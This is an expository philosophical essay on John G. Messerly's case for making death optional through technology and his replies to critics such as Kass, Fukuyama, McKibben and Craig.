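# John G. Messerly's defense of transhumanism and his replies to Kass, Fukuyama and McKibben

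## Messerly, transhumanism and its critics

John G. Messerly is an American philosopher and transhumanist. He thinks it is possible and desirable to use technology to overcome aging, death and other human limits, and he argues that people should be free to do so. His chief opponents are the physician and ethicist Leon Kass, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who for different reasons would leave human nature as it is. Messerly has also argued that large technological risks are worth taking, though in March 2026 he began to wonder whether he had been too optimistic about artificial intelligence.

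In *Death should be optional*, an essay that the online magazine Salon published in November 2014, Messerly asks whether people should be free to take a hypothetical pill that stops or reverses aging, and whether society should pay to develop it. He finds the first question straightforward. He thinks individuals should decide for themselves, including those who would rather die in the hope of an afterlife and those who take the pill and later want to end their lives. He expects few people to refuse it. People already spend heavily on vitamins and elixirs with little or no evidence behind them, so he guesses that a pill that worked would sell extremely well.

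Messerly admits that public funding is harder to justify. A society can let people buy a life-extending pill if it has no good reason to stop them, but taxing them to develop it requires some reason to think that longer lives would be good and that the research is a better use of the money than the alternatives. Messerly argues that societies spend vast sums on entertainment that would do more good in scientific research. That may be so, but research on aging also competes with vaccines and schools for funding. He concedes that the arguments for and against immortality have to stand on their own merits, and he and his critics disagree about those arguments.

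Some writers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, think technology may defeat death, while others think this extremely unlikely. Messerly says that as a non-scientist he cannot judge between them, and he claims only that plausible scenarios now exist. The computer scientist Bill Joy thinks the technologies are feasible but wrong to pursue. Messerly's dispute with Kass, Fukuyama and McKibben is also about whether anyone should want such technologies, not whether they will work.

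### Career and writings

Messerly received his doctorate in philosophy from Saint Louis University in 1992 and taught for many years in the philosophy and computer science departments at the University of Texas at Austin. Those details come from *New Affiliate Scholars* (2014), the notice announcing his affiliation with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that November. His computer science course was called "Philosophical Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics." In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), a post on his blog, he recalls assigning material in that course by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, so he was already familiar with the subject when he came to doubt his own optimism. He now describes himself as a retired philosophy professor.

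Messerly's early scholarship was on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. According to a profile by the Live Forever Club, a longevity website, he wrote *Piaget's Conception of Evolution* and contributed the article on Piaget's biology to the *Cambridge Companion to Piaget*. He remained interested in evolution, and by 2014 he was asking what technological and cosmic evolution might reveal about meaning in life. Meaning in life is the subject of his book *The Meaning of Life: Religious, Philosophical, Scientific, and Transhumanist Perspectives* and of his blog, "Reason and Meaning." An Oxford University Press resource page lists the blog alongside the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* as reading on the meaning of life.

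IEET is a think tank founded in 2004. Its *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024) describes a "technoprogressive" orientation, the view that technological progress can help people so long as the technologies are safe and everyone gets a fair share of them. Messerly also hopes that technology will help people, but he writes much more about individual freedom than about fair distribution.

His texts that bear on the dispute are these:

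- **2003:** *I'm glad the future doesn't need us*, a paper in the newsletter *SIGCAS Computers and Society*. It answers Joy, who had urged researchers in 2000 to give up work on AI, nanotechnology and genetics because of the dangers.
- **November 2014:** *Death should be optional*, the Salon essay and his main statement for a wide audience.
- **March 2016:** *Review of Michael Bess', Our Grandchildren Redesigned*, on a book about human enhancement by a historian at Vanderbilt University.
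- **2016:** a blog post that returns to Joy.
- **February to April 2026:** a run of roughly weekly blog posts. Several ask whether Buddhist and other accounts of the self can ease the fear of death, two in late March concern AI and human extinction, and one in April reprints W. Alex Foxworthy's *The Arrow and the Leap*, an essay on meaning for humans and AI, with Messerly's comments in brackets.

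Messerly's pieces are mostly short essays for general readers, so it would be unfair to expect the scholarly apparatus of a journal article. But the Salon essay gives Kass, Fukuyama and McKibben only one paragraph each and quotes no full sentence of Kass's, so anyone who wants to know whether Messerly's replies succeed has to go back to what the critics wrote. Several of the 2026 posts rely on AI-generated summaries, which Messerly labels openly. In the post of 22 March, he remarks that doing philosophy has suddenly become a matter of consulting AI. Readers of these posts need to distinguish his own judgments, which are often brief, from the summaries around them.

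### What transhumanism adds to humanism

The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 as a name for the belief that humanity could transcend itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. His paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) describes transhumanism as a loosely defined movement that had grown out of secular humanism and the Enlightenment over the previous two decades.

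In the Salon essay, Messerly defines transhumanism as the view that using technology to eliminate aging and overcome all other human limitations is both possible and desirable. Whether it is possible is a matter for science and engineering. Messerly disclaims expertise on the science, so his own contribution has to be about desirability, which is a matter of value.

Messerly's definition is close to the movement's official one. *Whereto Transhumanism?* (2007), by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, quotes the association's "Transhumanist FAQ," and some of the quoted phrases reappear almost unchanged in Messerly's essay. They describe people who are "resistant to disease and impervious to aging," and whose intellects are as far above any present genius as humans are above other primates. But Messerly leaves out the FAQ's phrase about making the technologies *widely available*, and he speaks of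 overcoming every limitation, which is much more ambitious than the FAQ's goal of greatly enhancing human capacities.

According to Messerly, transhumanists agree with humanists that human beings matter and that reason, freedom and tolerance make the world better. They add that humans can become more than human by changing themselves. Humanists have traditionally relied on education and training to improve people. Transhumanists consider these methods low-tech and want to use high technology to transform the species, so that humans direct their own evolution instead of waiting on natural selection. This aim rests on the view that humanity is still early in its development.

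The ambition to conquer aging is much older than transhumanism. In *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement* (2009), the sociologist James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, traces it through the Enlightenment. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1780 that within a thousand years medicine would prevent or cure all diseases, including old age, and the anarchist philosopher William Godwin asked in 1793 why man might not one day be immortal. Hughes tells this history for a political purpose, to show that support for enhancement belongs with progressive values. His examples show that respected humanists have long hoped to defeat death, but not that all humanists must share that hope. Kass, who does not share it, calls himself an old-fashioned humanist.

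In Bostrom's account, transhumanists also hold that individuals should have broad discretion over which technologies to apply to themselves ("morphological freedom"), and that parents should normally decide which reproductive technologies to use when having children ("reproductive freedom"). Messerly's pill involves only morphological freedom, since it changes the person who swallows it. That makes it a much easier case than a genetic alteration that parents choose for a child who cannot be asked.

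### Modest enhancement and radical change

Human enhancement means using technology to raise human abilities beyond their normal range, rather than to cure disease. Eyeglasses that correct poor sight are a treatment, whereas an implant that let its owner see in the dark would be an enhancement. The anti-aging pill is harder to classify. Halting aging is an enhancement because aging is normal, but the pill would presumably also prevent a great deal of heart disease and dementia, which is ordinary medicine.

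Enhancements also differ in size, and Messerly's review of Bess describes three levels. Low-level enhancement increases people's existing capabilities. Mid-level enhancement takes people beyond today's levels but leaves them recognizably human. High-level enhancement produces beings we would classify as transhuman or posthuman. Bess would start with the low level and gradually relax restrictions on the others as societies adapt. He especially fears the high level, because he thinks a person whose mind had expanded so radically would no longer be the same person, and because such beings might harm others. Messerly admires the book but finds this part less convincing, mainly because he thinks humanity runs a grave risk of extinction whatever it does.

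A *posthuman*, in this literature, is a being descended or made from humans whose abilities differ so much from ours that we would no longer call it human. Bostrom suggests that posthumans might have, for example, indefinitely long healthy lives, far greater intellects, control over their own emotions and perhaps entirely new senses. The FAQ describes them as "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards," and Agar asks what those standards are and whether anyone should trust them. He recalls that in Europe's age of exploration, people met others who seemed so strange that each side took the other for a different species. Looking different was a poor test of who was human, and Messerly offers no better one. He says only that people at the posthuman stage would not be recognizable as human.

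Messerly thinks that an indefinitely long, healthy and active life would probably make anyone posthuman, provided that they went on accumulating memories, skills and intelligence. If he is right, a modest intervention like the pill can lead to a radical result given enough time, even though someone who took it would wake up the next day with the same memories, tastes and intelligence. A person could therefore support the pill without noticing that it could also make people posthuman. This helps the critics as much as Messerly, because it means that nobody can accept unlimited life extension and postpone the argument about human nature.

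### The "bioconservatives"

*Bioconservatism* is the view that people should not use technology to alter human nature in fundamental ways. The word came into use among the view's opponents. It is uncertain who used it first, but Dale Carrico's *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* (2004) contains an early definition. Carrico, then a doctoral candidate in rhetoric at Berkeley and a fellow of IEET, wanted to replace "luddite," which he thought insulting and often false, since most people who oppose one technology rely on many others and are grateful for them. He provisionally defined bioconservatism as a general wariness of new technology, together with firm resistance to modifying people by genetic, prosthetic or cognitive means.

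Carrico did not much like the word "transhumanist" either. He proposed "tech-progressive" as the counterpart to "bioconservative." A tech-progressive supports such modification under democratic regulation that shares its costs and benefits fairly. Carrico warned against dividing people into two separate groups, because many will lean tech-progressive on some technologies and bioconservative on others.

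The debate split into camps anyway. A year later Bostrom set bioconservatives against transhumanists and counted Kass, Fukuyama and McKibben among the bioconservatives, though he granted that the division was crude. By 2007 Agar was calling bioconservatives the transhumanists' most implacable foes, and he noted that "bio-Luddites" was a ruder name for them. Hughes then treated the two positions as opposite ends of a new political axis, separate from the economic and cultural ones. In his account, bioconservatives on the right act mainly from religious authority, group loyalty and a fear of spiritual pollution, while those on the left act mainly from concern for equality, liberty and the public good.

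The label "bioconservative" is convenient, but it attributes particular views to the people it describes. Carrico says bioconservatives defend "the natural" as a moral standard, and Bostrom says they often want broad bans. Someone could hold neither view and still oppose a particular enhancement because it was unsafe or because only the rich could afford it. Messerly doesn't use the word in the Salon essay, but he calls his opponents "the defenders of death," which is harsher.

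Three critics matter most here. Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist by training, chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005. The relevant texts are his essays on aging and mortality from those years, such as "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls." Francis Fukuyama, a Stanford political scientist who sat on the same council, wrote *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) and, in a short 2004 essay, called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer and a scholar at Middlebury College, made his case in *Enough* (2003).

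## The case for making death optional

Messerly argues that death should be optional because adults should be free to decide about their own lives and because a life that ends cannot be fully meaningful. He gives both reasons in the last paragraph of the Salon essay, but they are worth separating because the argument from freedom could succeed even if living forever turned out to be impossible or dull.

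### The argument from freedom

Messerly does not number his premises, but the argument seems to be this:

1. Competent adults have a right to make decisions about their own lives, unless someone has a good reason to stop them.
2. Whether to use life extension is a decision about one's own life.
3. So competent adults should be free to use life extension or to refuse it.

The first premise adds an exception to Messerly's argument. He speaks simply of respecting the right of autonomous individuals to choose, but hardly anyone thinks this right has no limits.

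Messerly extends the argument beyond a pill. He thinks someone close to death should be free to move their consciousness into a younger cloned body, a robot or a virtual reality, if it were possible. It is less clear what that person would be choosing, because if the mind in the new body were only a copy, the transfer would kill the patient and create someone else. Messerly could still permit it, since he thinks people should also be free to end their lives, but a patient who mistook death for survival would not have made an informed choice.

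The second premise is easier to doubt. People who live for centuries could keep their jobs, houses and political offices all that time, and if nearly everyone took the pill, those who refused might feel social pressure to take it too. But ordinary medicine has similar effects. Heart surgery on an eighty-year-old executive may delay a younger colleague's promotion, yet few people think the executive should have to refuse the operation. Effects on other people might justify term limits or new taxes, but they would have to be very severe to justify making people die.

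Messerly also predicts that the debate will become moot once the technology works, because almost everyone will choose to live as long as possible and the naysayers will get used to it. He admits that this would not make the technology desirable, and he is right, since people often choose things that are bad for them. The argument from freedom supports allowing the pill without showing that anyone should take it.

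### Reasons for wanting a posthuman life

To explain why anyone would want to become posthuman, Messerly reports what transhumanists want. Besides great intellects and freedom from disease and aging, they yearn, he writes, for control over their desires and moods, for a greater capacity for pleasure, love and art, and for states of consciousness that present human brains cannot reach. The whole list, and even his claim that a long enough life would probably make anyone posthuman, can be found almost word for word in the current version of the Transhumanist FAQ, Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism*. (Humanity+ is the later name of the association that Bostrom co-founded.)

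Several of these goods have little to do with length of life. A person could master her moods and stop resenting petty things in a life of seventy years. Wisdom, however, takes time. The Salon essay contains an eloquent passage about the maturity of Beethoven's last quartets and of the late works of Sophocles, Russell and Shaw, which then invites readers to imagine Franklin, Newton or Einstein enriching the world for centuries. This passage is not Messerly's either, though it appears in his essay without quotation marks. Humanity+ quotes it as a sales pitch from the Cryonics Institute, which freezes people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

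The examples are uneven. Sophocles, Russell and Shaw all lived to about ninety or beyond, but Beethoven died at 56, so a very long life cannot explain his last quartets. And if people like Newton could live for centuries, dictators could too. Still, many people would plausibly go on learning if their health held out, which is a good reason to want more decades, perhaps even centuries, but not yet a reason to want eternity.

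Messerly speaks for himself when he says that he wants more freedom and that death destroys the possibility of complete meaning. Transhumanists need not accept the claim about meaning. In *Transhumanism does not require immortality*, the philosopher Max More argues that the movement is compatible with immortality but does not depend on anyone achieving it.

### The argument from full meaning

Messerly sets out this argument most clearly in a blog post, "The Meaning of Life in Brief." The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig and his host, Kevin Harris, read much of it aloud in Reasonable Faith's *Transhumanism and the Meaning of Life* (2015), an episode of Craig's podcast from 26 April of that year. *Full meaning* is Messerly's term for a life whose goodness is unlimited in both duration and quality. His argument runs as follows:

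1. A life is fully meaningful only if it is unlimited in duration and in goodness.
2. Death limits a life's duration.
3. So nobody who dies has a fully meaningful life.
4. Technology might defeat death, and it might also enlarge consciousness without limit and so make life unlimitedly good.
5. So technology might make fully meaningful lives possible.

In the Salon essay, Messerly adds that the loss of complete meaning is reason enough to desire immortality for all conscious beings. But he writes in the blog post that "we have no guarantees," since technology might bring a utopia, a dystopia or our destruction. He also says that even if our descendants have a glorious future, we may not be there to share it.

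Messerly also doesn't think that mortal lives are meaningless. He is more moderate than Waghorn (2024), who argues in *Death Prevents Our Lives from Being Meaningful* that death prevents a life from being meaningful on balance. Waghorn's opponents hold the "imperfection thesis," the view that a life can be meaningful by relating to something less than the greatest value anyone can conceive. Messerly agrees with them about meaning and demands perfection only for *full* meaning. This position is sensible, but it makes his first premise close to a definition. If "fully" means "without any limit," then a finite life is not fully meaningful, just as a finite line is not infinitely long. This leaves open why anyone should mind that their life lacks full meaning.

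Messerly answers that we know "in our bones" that death is not for the better, as the wailing at funerals reveals. Grief is evidence that losing someone is terrible. But most mourners would be overjoyed to have the person back for another twenty years, and they do not usually weep because the person's life was finite. The philosophy teacher Dan Pollen, in *Who Wants to Live Forever* (2026), suggests that most people who say they want immortality really want more time for what matters to them, which explains the grief at funerals better than Messerly's answer does.

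Messerly derives a purpose for human life from the ideal of full meaning. In *Cosmic Evolution and the Meaning of Life* (2015), he writes that we are here to reduce, and ideally remove, our mental, physical and moral limits, and to reshape the world so that meaning can emerge. In practice, he says, this involves becoming better thinkers, friends, artists and parents, and caring for the planet. The moral limits he wants to remove are therefore presumably moral weaknesses, not moral rules.

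Messerly accepts that humanity may fail, and he thinks that if it does, life will not have been fully meaningful. Oddly, this means nobody alive today can know whether their life is fully meaningful, because that depends on what happens in the far future and on whether they are somehow still part of it.

### Craig's reply

Like Messerly, Craig thinks that life has objective meaning only if there is immortality and infinite goodness, both of which he thinks God supplies. But he wants immortality for a different reason. He says in the Reasonable Faith podcast that if death is the end, everyone winds up the same no matter how they lived. Nagasawa, in *Pro-Immortalism and Pro-Mortalism*, describes this as the typical argument for preferring immortality, which is that saints and sinners die alike and nothing they did will matter in millions of years. Messerly does not need that argument, because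 he thinks a mortal life can matter.

Craig's main objection comes from physics. He grants that robotics and genetic engineering might prolong life for a while, and that people might flee to other planets or galaxies before the sun swells and burns the Earth. But as the universe expands, it will use up its energy. The stars will go out, and both bodies and machines will stop working. Physicists call this the heat death of the universe, and Craig concludes from it that technological immortality is a "fairy story."

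This is a serious objection to the argument from meaning. On that argument, full meaning requires an endless life, and a trillion years is no closer to endless than eighty. Humanity+ concedes much of the point. It says that under the most favored cosmological models, a civilization can reach only a finite amount of matter and energy, though it adds that fundamental physics is unfinished and that theoretical schemes for infinite computation come and go every few years. The objection does not affect the argument from freedom, since the eventual burning out of the stars is no reason to forbid life-extending treatment such as heart surgery.

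Messerly has recently taken different positions on whether life can continue indefinitely. In *Will Durant On Life and Death*, his post of 15 March 2026, he wrote that it almost certainly will not, given the probable fate of the cosmos. He raised this fact against Durant, as Craig had raised it against him. Then on 19 April he reprinted *The Arrow and the Leap*, in which Foxworthy argues that nobody should treat the heat death as certain, because we understand only about five percent of the universe's energy content and our two best physical theories are incompatible. "Ok. I'll accept this skepticism," Messerly wrote in brackets. He also agreed that nobody can rule out intelligence finding a way through or around the heat death, and credited Kurzweil with a similar point.

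The two posts are consistent if Messerly thinks that the end of all life is probable but not certain. But then his hope for endless life depends on present physics being wrong in a way that helps. It may be wrong in that way, but a possibility that nobody can rule out is much weaker than what he claimed in "The Meaning of Life in Brief", where he had called it "plausible" that science could make fully meaningful lives possible.

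Craig also objects that a larger consciousness need not be a better one. "You could have an evil infinite consciousness," he says. This seems right. Messerly asks why science could not infinitely enlarge consciousness if it can overcome death, and then treats the enlarged consciousness as though it were infinitely good. But a vast mind could be cruel or miserable. Messerly could reply that technology might improve people's characters as well as their intellects, but he would have to explain how, and he does not do so in the blog post. A book he found compelling in March 2026 predicts that a superintelligent AI would not care about humans at all, and it is hard to accept that prediction while assuming that greater minds are kinder.

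Craig complains that Messerly has no argument for his claim about the purpose of life and "just asserts it." That is fair to the blog post. *Cosmic Evolution and the Meaning of Life*, which appeared five months after the podcast, comes a little closer to an argument. Messerly writes there that the possibility of infinitely long and good lives brings our purpose into focus. He may mean that if full meaning is the best thing we could have, and our limits keep us from it, we have reason to remove them. Anyone who wants full meaning should probably accept this. But it does not show that someone content to raise children and keep a garden has mistaken the purpose of life.

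Messerly cannot simply infer the purpose from the history of the universe either, because by his own account cosmic evolution does not guarantee a more meaningful future. In his April notes he says he has never been convinced that the naturalistic fallacy, roughly the mistake of inferring what is good from what is natural, is a fallacy. He gives no reason, and the remark is hard to reconcile with his reply to people who think death is good because it is natural.

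Craig's alternative also has problems. Messerly had asked how being part of a god's plan could give a life meaning when being part of one's parents' plan does not. Craig answers that God is goodness itself, but this answer works only if such a God exists, and he does not argue for that in the podcast. He is more convincing when he rejects Messerly's claim that religion rests mainly on the fear of death. Messerly offers no evidence for the claim, and Craig points out that explaining where a belief came from does not show that it is false.

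### Tedium and the self

One objection to endless life would apply even if technology could somehow outlast the stars. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in a 1973 paper, "The Makropulos Case," that such a life would not be worth wanting. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has reached the age of 342 by taking an elixir. She is so weary of life that she refuses to take any more and dies.

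Williams, as Pollen explains, distinguishes two kinds of desire. Conditional desires, such as the desire for food, matter only if one is going to stay alive. Categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book, give one a reason to stay alive. Williams then poses a dilemma for someone who wants to live forever. If her character stays the same, she will eventually exhaust her categorical desires and become so bored that death is preferable. If her character keeps changing, she may avoid boredom, but the person enjoying life will eventually not be the person who wanted to live forever.

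The claim about boredom is probably too strong. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, distinguish several kinds of boredom and immortality, and argue that immortality does not have to be boring. Love, art and philosophy may keep engaging people, and those who learn a lot tend to find more they want to learn. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, is more cautious and thinks that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

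Tedium is not much of an objection to the argument from freedom, because Elina could stop taking her elixir and Messerly would let anyone do the same. It is a much bigger problem for the argument from meaning. Suppose someone lives happily for nine hundred years, feels that she has done what she wanted, and chooses to die. By Messerly's standard her life was not fully meaningful, which is a strange criticism to make of it.

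Messerly could reply that posthumans would not get bored as we do. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Would Immortality Be Desirable* (2012) notes that Williams was imagining an endless but recognizably human life, not a godlike one. Humanity+ suggests that a bored immortal should raise her intelligence further, since humans already enjoy art and mathematics that mean nothing to apes. But this makes the other half of the dilemma worse, because someone who needs a new mind every few thousand years to stay interested may no longer be the same person.

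The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Messerly discusses in *Derek Parfit: Do We Live On After Death?* (8 March 2026), offers a solution. Parfit thought that personal identity consists in connections such as memories and intentions, which come in degrees, and that they matter more than strict identity. An immortal who accepted this could change gradually without worrying about whether she was still the same person. But Parfit also concluded that his own death was less bad than he had thought. His life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he changed his view, the walls disappeared, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others. So Messerly cannot easily use Parfit to defend immortality without also weakening the desire for it.

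### Consolation and resistance in 2026

Messerly finds Parfit consoling. He ends the post with Bertrand Russell's advice to widen one's interests until one's life merges with the universal life, as a river merges with the sea, and comments, "If we must die, perhaps this is our best response." The "if" matters because it lets him accept the advice as a way of coping with a death that nobody can yet avoid while still wanting to avoid it.

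He had reacted similarly to Buddhism two weeks earlier, in *Does The Buddhist Doctrine of Anatta Help Us Overcome The Fear Of Death?* (22 February 2026), which considers the doctrine that no permanent, unchanging self exists. He thinks the doctrine fits modern science better than belief in a soul does, and he finds some comfort in thinking of himself as a process that in some way continues after death. He also agrees with Buddhists that attachment causes suffering, but he hesitates over their advice to give it up, because attachment to other people may be part of what makes life worth living.

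On 1 March, in *Eastern Philosophy On The (Non) Self*, Messerly adds that he can still worry that "my particular process of change will come to an end." This is a good reply to the idea that there is no permanent self, because a river has no permanent essence either, but it can still dry up, and the people who live beside it have reason to care.

Will Durant, the American historian and philosopher, went further and suggested that death serves life. If we are cells in life's body, he wrote in 1929, then we die so that life can stay young and strong. Messerly likes the image of cells in a body and allows that death may clear away the old as a forest fire renews a forest, but he doubts that our deaths benefit our descendants. It seems wasteful to him that conscious beings must start over each time, relearning old truths and unlearning old falsehoods. He does not consider a reply Durant might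 make, that the young also discard falsehoods their elders would never give up. Still, if the young do benefit, the same benefit might be possible with less loss, for instance by having older people retire.

Messerly's note of 19 April is more modest than anything in the 2014 essay. Foxworthy had written that ending does not make a life meaningless, any more than the fading of its last note makes a symphony pointless. Messerly replied that "a longer life is potentially more meaningful than a shorter one." This is much weaker than the claim that death eradicates the possibility of complete meaning. It does not imply that any life has to be endless, and "potentially" allows for long lives that are wasted, wicked or dull.

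Messerly does not retract his older claim that only an endless life is complete, and it is compatible with the weaker claim that longer lives are often better. But the weaker claim is much easier to defend. It can be true even if the universe ends in heat death, and even if an endless life would eventually bore us as Elina Makropulos's long life bored her. It gives people a good reason to take the pill but not to want immortality, because extra years can add meaning to a life even if a life of five hundred good years lacks nothing.

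## Replies to Kass, Fukuyama and McKibben

Messerly makes the modest claim that a longer life is potentially more meaningful. Few people would dispute this, but Leon Kass comes close, because he thinks people benefit from dying at about the age nature sets. Fukuyama worries more about what enhancement would do to equal rights, and McKibben about what it would do to children and their achievements. Messerly answers all three together in a few paragraphs of the Salon essay, so it isn't always clear which critic he is answering. Some of his replies work well against one critic but badly against another.

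### Kass on the blessings of mortality

Kass argues in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* that it is good for each of us that human life has a built-in limit. ("L'Chaim" is the Jewish toast "to life.") He adapted the article, published in First Things, from a lecture he gave in Jerusalem in May 2000. He does not think anyone's death is a good event, and he sees no virtue in the death of a child or young adult.

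Kass mentions four benefits of a limited lifespan. It keeps us interested in life; he asks whether professional tennis players would really enjoy playing 25 percent more games if people lived twenty years longer. It makes us serious, because knowing that our time is limited gives us a reason to do something worthwhile. Homer's immortal gods, by contrast, lead shallow lives. It may also deepen our love of beautiful things, which, like us, do not last. And it makes nobility possible, because only someone who can die can sacrifice their life for others.

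The tennis example is weaker than it looks, because a player tired of tennis could spend the extra twenty years on something else. Kass admits that for people who want to understand the world, a longer life might be "simply a boon," and that the best friendships might keep growing. He suspects these are rare exceptions, but learning and friendship are two of the best reasons for wanting to live longer. The argument about nobility applies only to people who cannot die. Someone who had taken Messerly's pill could still drown while saving a stranger, and would give up many more years of life by doing so.

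Kass's argument about children is harder to answer. He thinks the wish to stay young forever is hostile to children, because they will take our place. He also thinks most people eventually stop seeing the world with fresh eyes, however healthy they are, and that the young bring back hope and indignation at injustice. Nobody has yet been old in a young body, so it is hard to know whether he is right about that. But if hardly anyone died, a crowded world would have room for very few births, and Messerly does not discuss this problem in the Salon essay.

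Messerly would naturally reply that Kass may refuse the pill and let others take it. *Indefinite Longevity (or the Dilemma of Vampires)*, a First Things article sympathetic to Kass, argues that people can accept an inevitable death, but that it may be too much to ask them to choose death for the sake of love or greatness. If so, making death optional would be a real loss for Kass and people who share his outlook, even if nobody forced them to take the pill. That loss does not seem large enough to justify withholding the pill from everyone else, and Kass would still be mortal if he took it, since it would not protect him from accidents.

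### Nature and precedent

Messerly replies to the objection that we are tampering with nature by saying that being natural does not make something good or bad. Kass (2003) agrees in "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls," writing that only people "not thinking very hard" will object to biotechnology because it is artificial. He counts smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease among nature's gifts, and thinks nature can guide us only where there is something good in those gifts.

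But Kass and Fukuyama sometimes rely on nature more heavily than this. In the First Things essay, Kass asks whether evolution might have selected the human life span because it helps us raise and teach the next generation. Fukuyama, in an interview quoted in Reason (2015), says that for evolutionary reasons "there is a good reason why we die when we do." Messerly's reply succeeds here, because natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, which need not be good for the people concerned. Most biologists who study aging also think it evolved because selection is weak in old age, not because death benefits the species.

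Messerly adds that for most of history it was natural to die before 30, so we already live unnaturally long lives and few people complain. The figure is misleading, because the average age at death was low largely as a result of child deaths, and people who survived childhood often reached their sixties. Kass distinguishes the average life span from the maximum and worries mainly about attempts to raise the maximum, so he can welcome the fall in child deaths without contradicting himself.

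The precedent is something of a problem for Kass, because he has trouble saying how long a life should be. In First Things he asks how many extra years would be reasonable and admits that "we have no answer to this question." He takes this to show that our desire for more life has no limit. But if no principle favors 120 years, it is hard to see what principle favors 80, except that we are used to it. In 2003 he did suggest that a good life lasts roughly three generations, with a time to grow up, a time to flourish and raise successors, and a time to savor life and support one's descendants. This is attractive, but it doesn't fix a number of years. People who had children at 60 and lived in good health to 180 could have lives of the same shape.

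Messerly's other precedent is in vitro fertilization (IVF), which he says had none of the dire consequences Kass predicted and now goes mostly unnoticed. Kass (1979), writing shortly after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, recalled that in 1972 he had thought it would be foolish to acquire and use such powers. Others were more alarmed. Lantos writes in *IVF, Culture Wars, and "Joy"* that the Nobel laureate James Watson assumed IVF babies would have birth defects and need to be euthanized. Millions of people have since been born through IVF, most of them healthy.

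A defender of Kass claims in *And They Make Fun of Leon Kass* (First Things) that studies have now vindicated his warnings about the risk to children, but gives no figures. Researchers have found somewhat higher rates of problems such as premature birth, which is a reason to be careful but hardly to call the technology foolish. A writer in Commonweal makes the fairer point that nobody knows how much the early experiments damaged fetuses, and that hardly anyone asked once the experiments had succeeded. So Messerly is broadly right about the medical outcome, though it may have been partly due to luck.

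Messerly also attributes to Kass the fear that IVF would obscure truths about human life and society. Kass expects people to grow used to such losses. He wrote in 2003 that if we come to think of an altered human nature as normal, "we shall have forgotten what we lost." So the fact that people no longer notice IVF does not refute his fear. But a loss that nobody can detect is hard to believe in. After almost fifty years of IVF, Kass ought to be able to point to something that families who used it lack.

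### Enhancement as a substitute for virtue

Messerly correctly reports that Kass fears enhancement will replace the traditional virtues. Kass writes that people whose bad behavior is controlled by drugs do not learn self-control, and that "a drug to induce fearlessness does not produce courage." He argues that someone who becomes braver by facing what frightens her can understand how doing so changed her, whereas a drug would change her without her understanding, in human terms, what had happened. He doubts that the result would fully be hers. He makes exceptions for drugs that steady a surgeon's hand or keep a pianist's palms dry, which he does not consider cheating because the skill still comes from the surgeon or the pianist.

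This argument has some force against the mood control that Messerly says transhumanists want, but almost none against the anti-aging pill. People do not currently stay young through good character, so a pill that kept them young would not deprive anyone of an achievement.

In the Salon essay, Messerly comes closest to a reply when he remarks that being human does not guarantee being humane. He quotes Hegel's description of history as a "slaughter-bench" and adds that we can surely do better than what mutation and selection have produced. Kass could answer that a drugged population would be harmless without being good. That may be true, but the distinction would matter less to people whom a violent man had stopped beating. A substitute for a virtue can be worth having when the virtue's purpose is partly to protect others. Kass's objection is stronger for love, learning and music, because most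 people want the activity itself as well as the feeling it brings.

### Fukuyama on equal rights

Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, grants that the human race is "a pretty sorry mess" and that the transhumanist project can look reasonable, especially in small steps. His main fear concerns equality. He argues roughly as follows:

1. People have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than differences in color, beauty or intelligence.
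2. Enhancement would change that essence in some people and not in others.
3. So enhancement would threaten the basis of equal rights.

In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama calls the human essence "Factor X." Coleman (2003), reviewing the book for the Christian Century, lists the ingredients of Factor X as reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. Coleman agrees that rights must be based on human nature, but he finds Fukuyama's account of it thin and asks why it leaves out faith, hope, love and sin.

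Messerly asks why his opponents treat human nature as sacrosanct when its record is so bloody. Fukuyama uses the word "sacrosanct" for the line that advanced societies have drawn around human beings, which entitles everyone inside it to political and legal equality. That line has never depended on people being good, and it includes even murderers. So even if Messerly is right that human nature is nothing to be proud of, Fukuyama could still be right that equal rights depend on our sharing it.

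Messerly remarks in parentheses that there is plenty of inequality today. This answers someone who would ban a treatment merely because the rich will get it first, since that would rule out much of medicine, but it does not answer Fukuyama. He fears a difference between people so deep that they would no longer think a billionaire and a cleaner should have the same vote, as they do now. Existing inequality makes that worse because it largely determines who would be enhanced first. Kass needs this argument less. Reason quotes him asking whether it would not be "the ultimate injustice" if only some people could afford a deathless existence, but in the original essay he is reporting what other critics say. In 2003 he compared complaints about unequal access to a diner's saying, "The food is contaminated, but why are my portions so small?"

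Bostrom replies to Fukuyama more fully than Messerly does. In *Transhumanism*, Bostrom (2004) points out that Fukuyama has to assume that humans have a unique essence, that only those who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. Bostrom doubts that any such essence exists, since the human gene pool is always changing, but he concentrates on the other two assumptions. He argues that we would not deny moral status to a visitor from space who had consciousness and moral agency just because she wasn't human. If the essence is defined broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, enhancement would not remove it, because people with better memories and longer lives can still tell right from wrong. Liberal democracies have only ever held that people are equal under the law, not that they are equal in their abilities.

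Bostrom's reply defeats the argument as Fukuyama states it. It is less satisfactory as a general account of equality, because newborns are not moral agents but we still give them rights. Fukuyama can't easily use this objection against Bostrom, though, since newborns do not reason, speak or make moral choices either.

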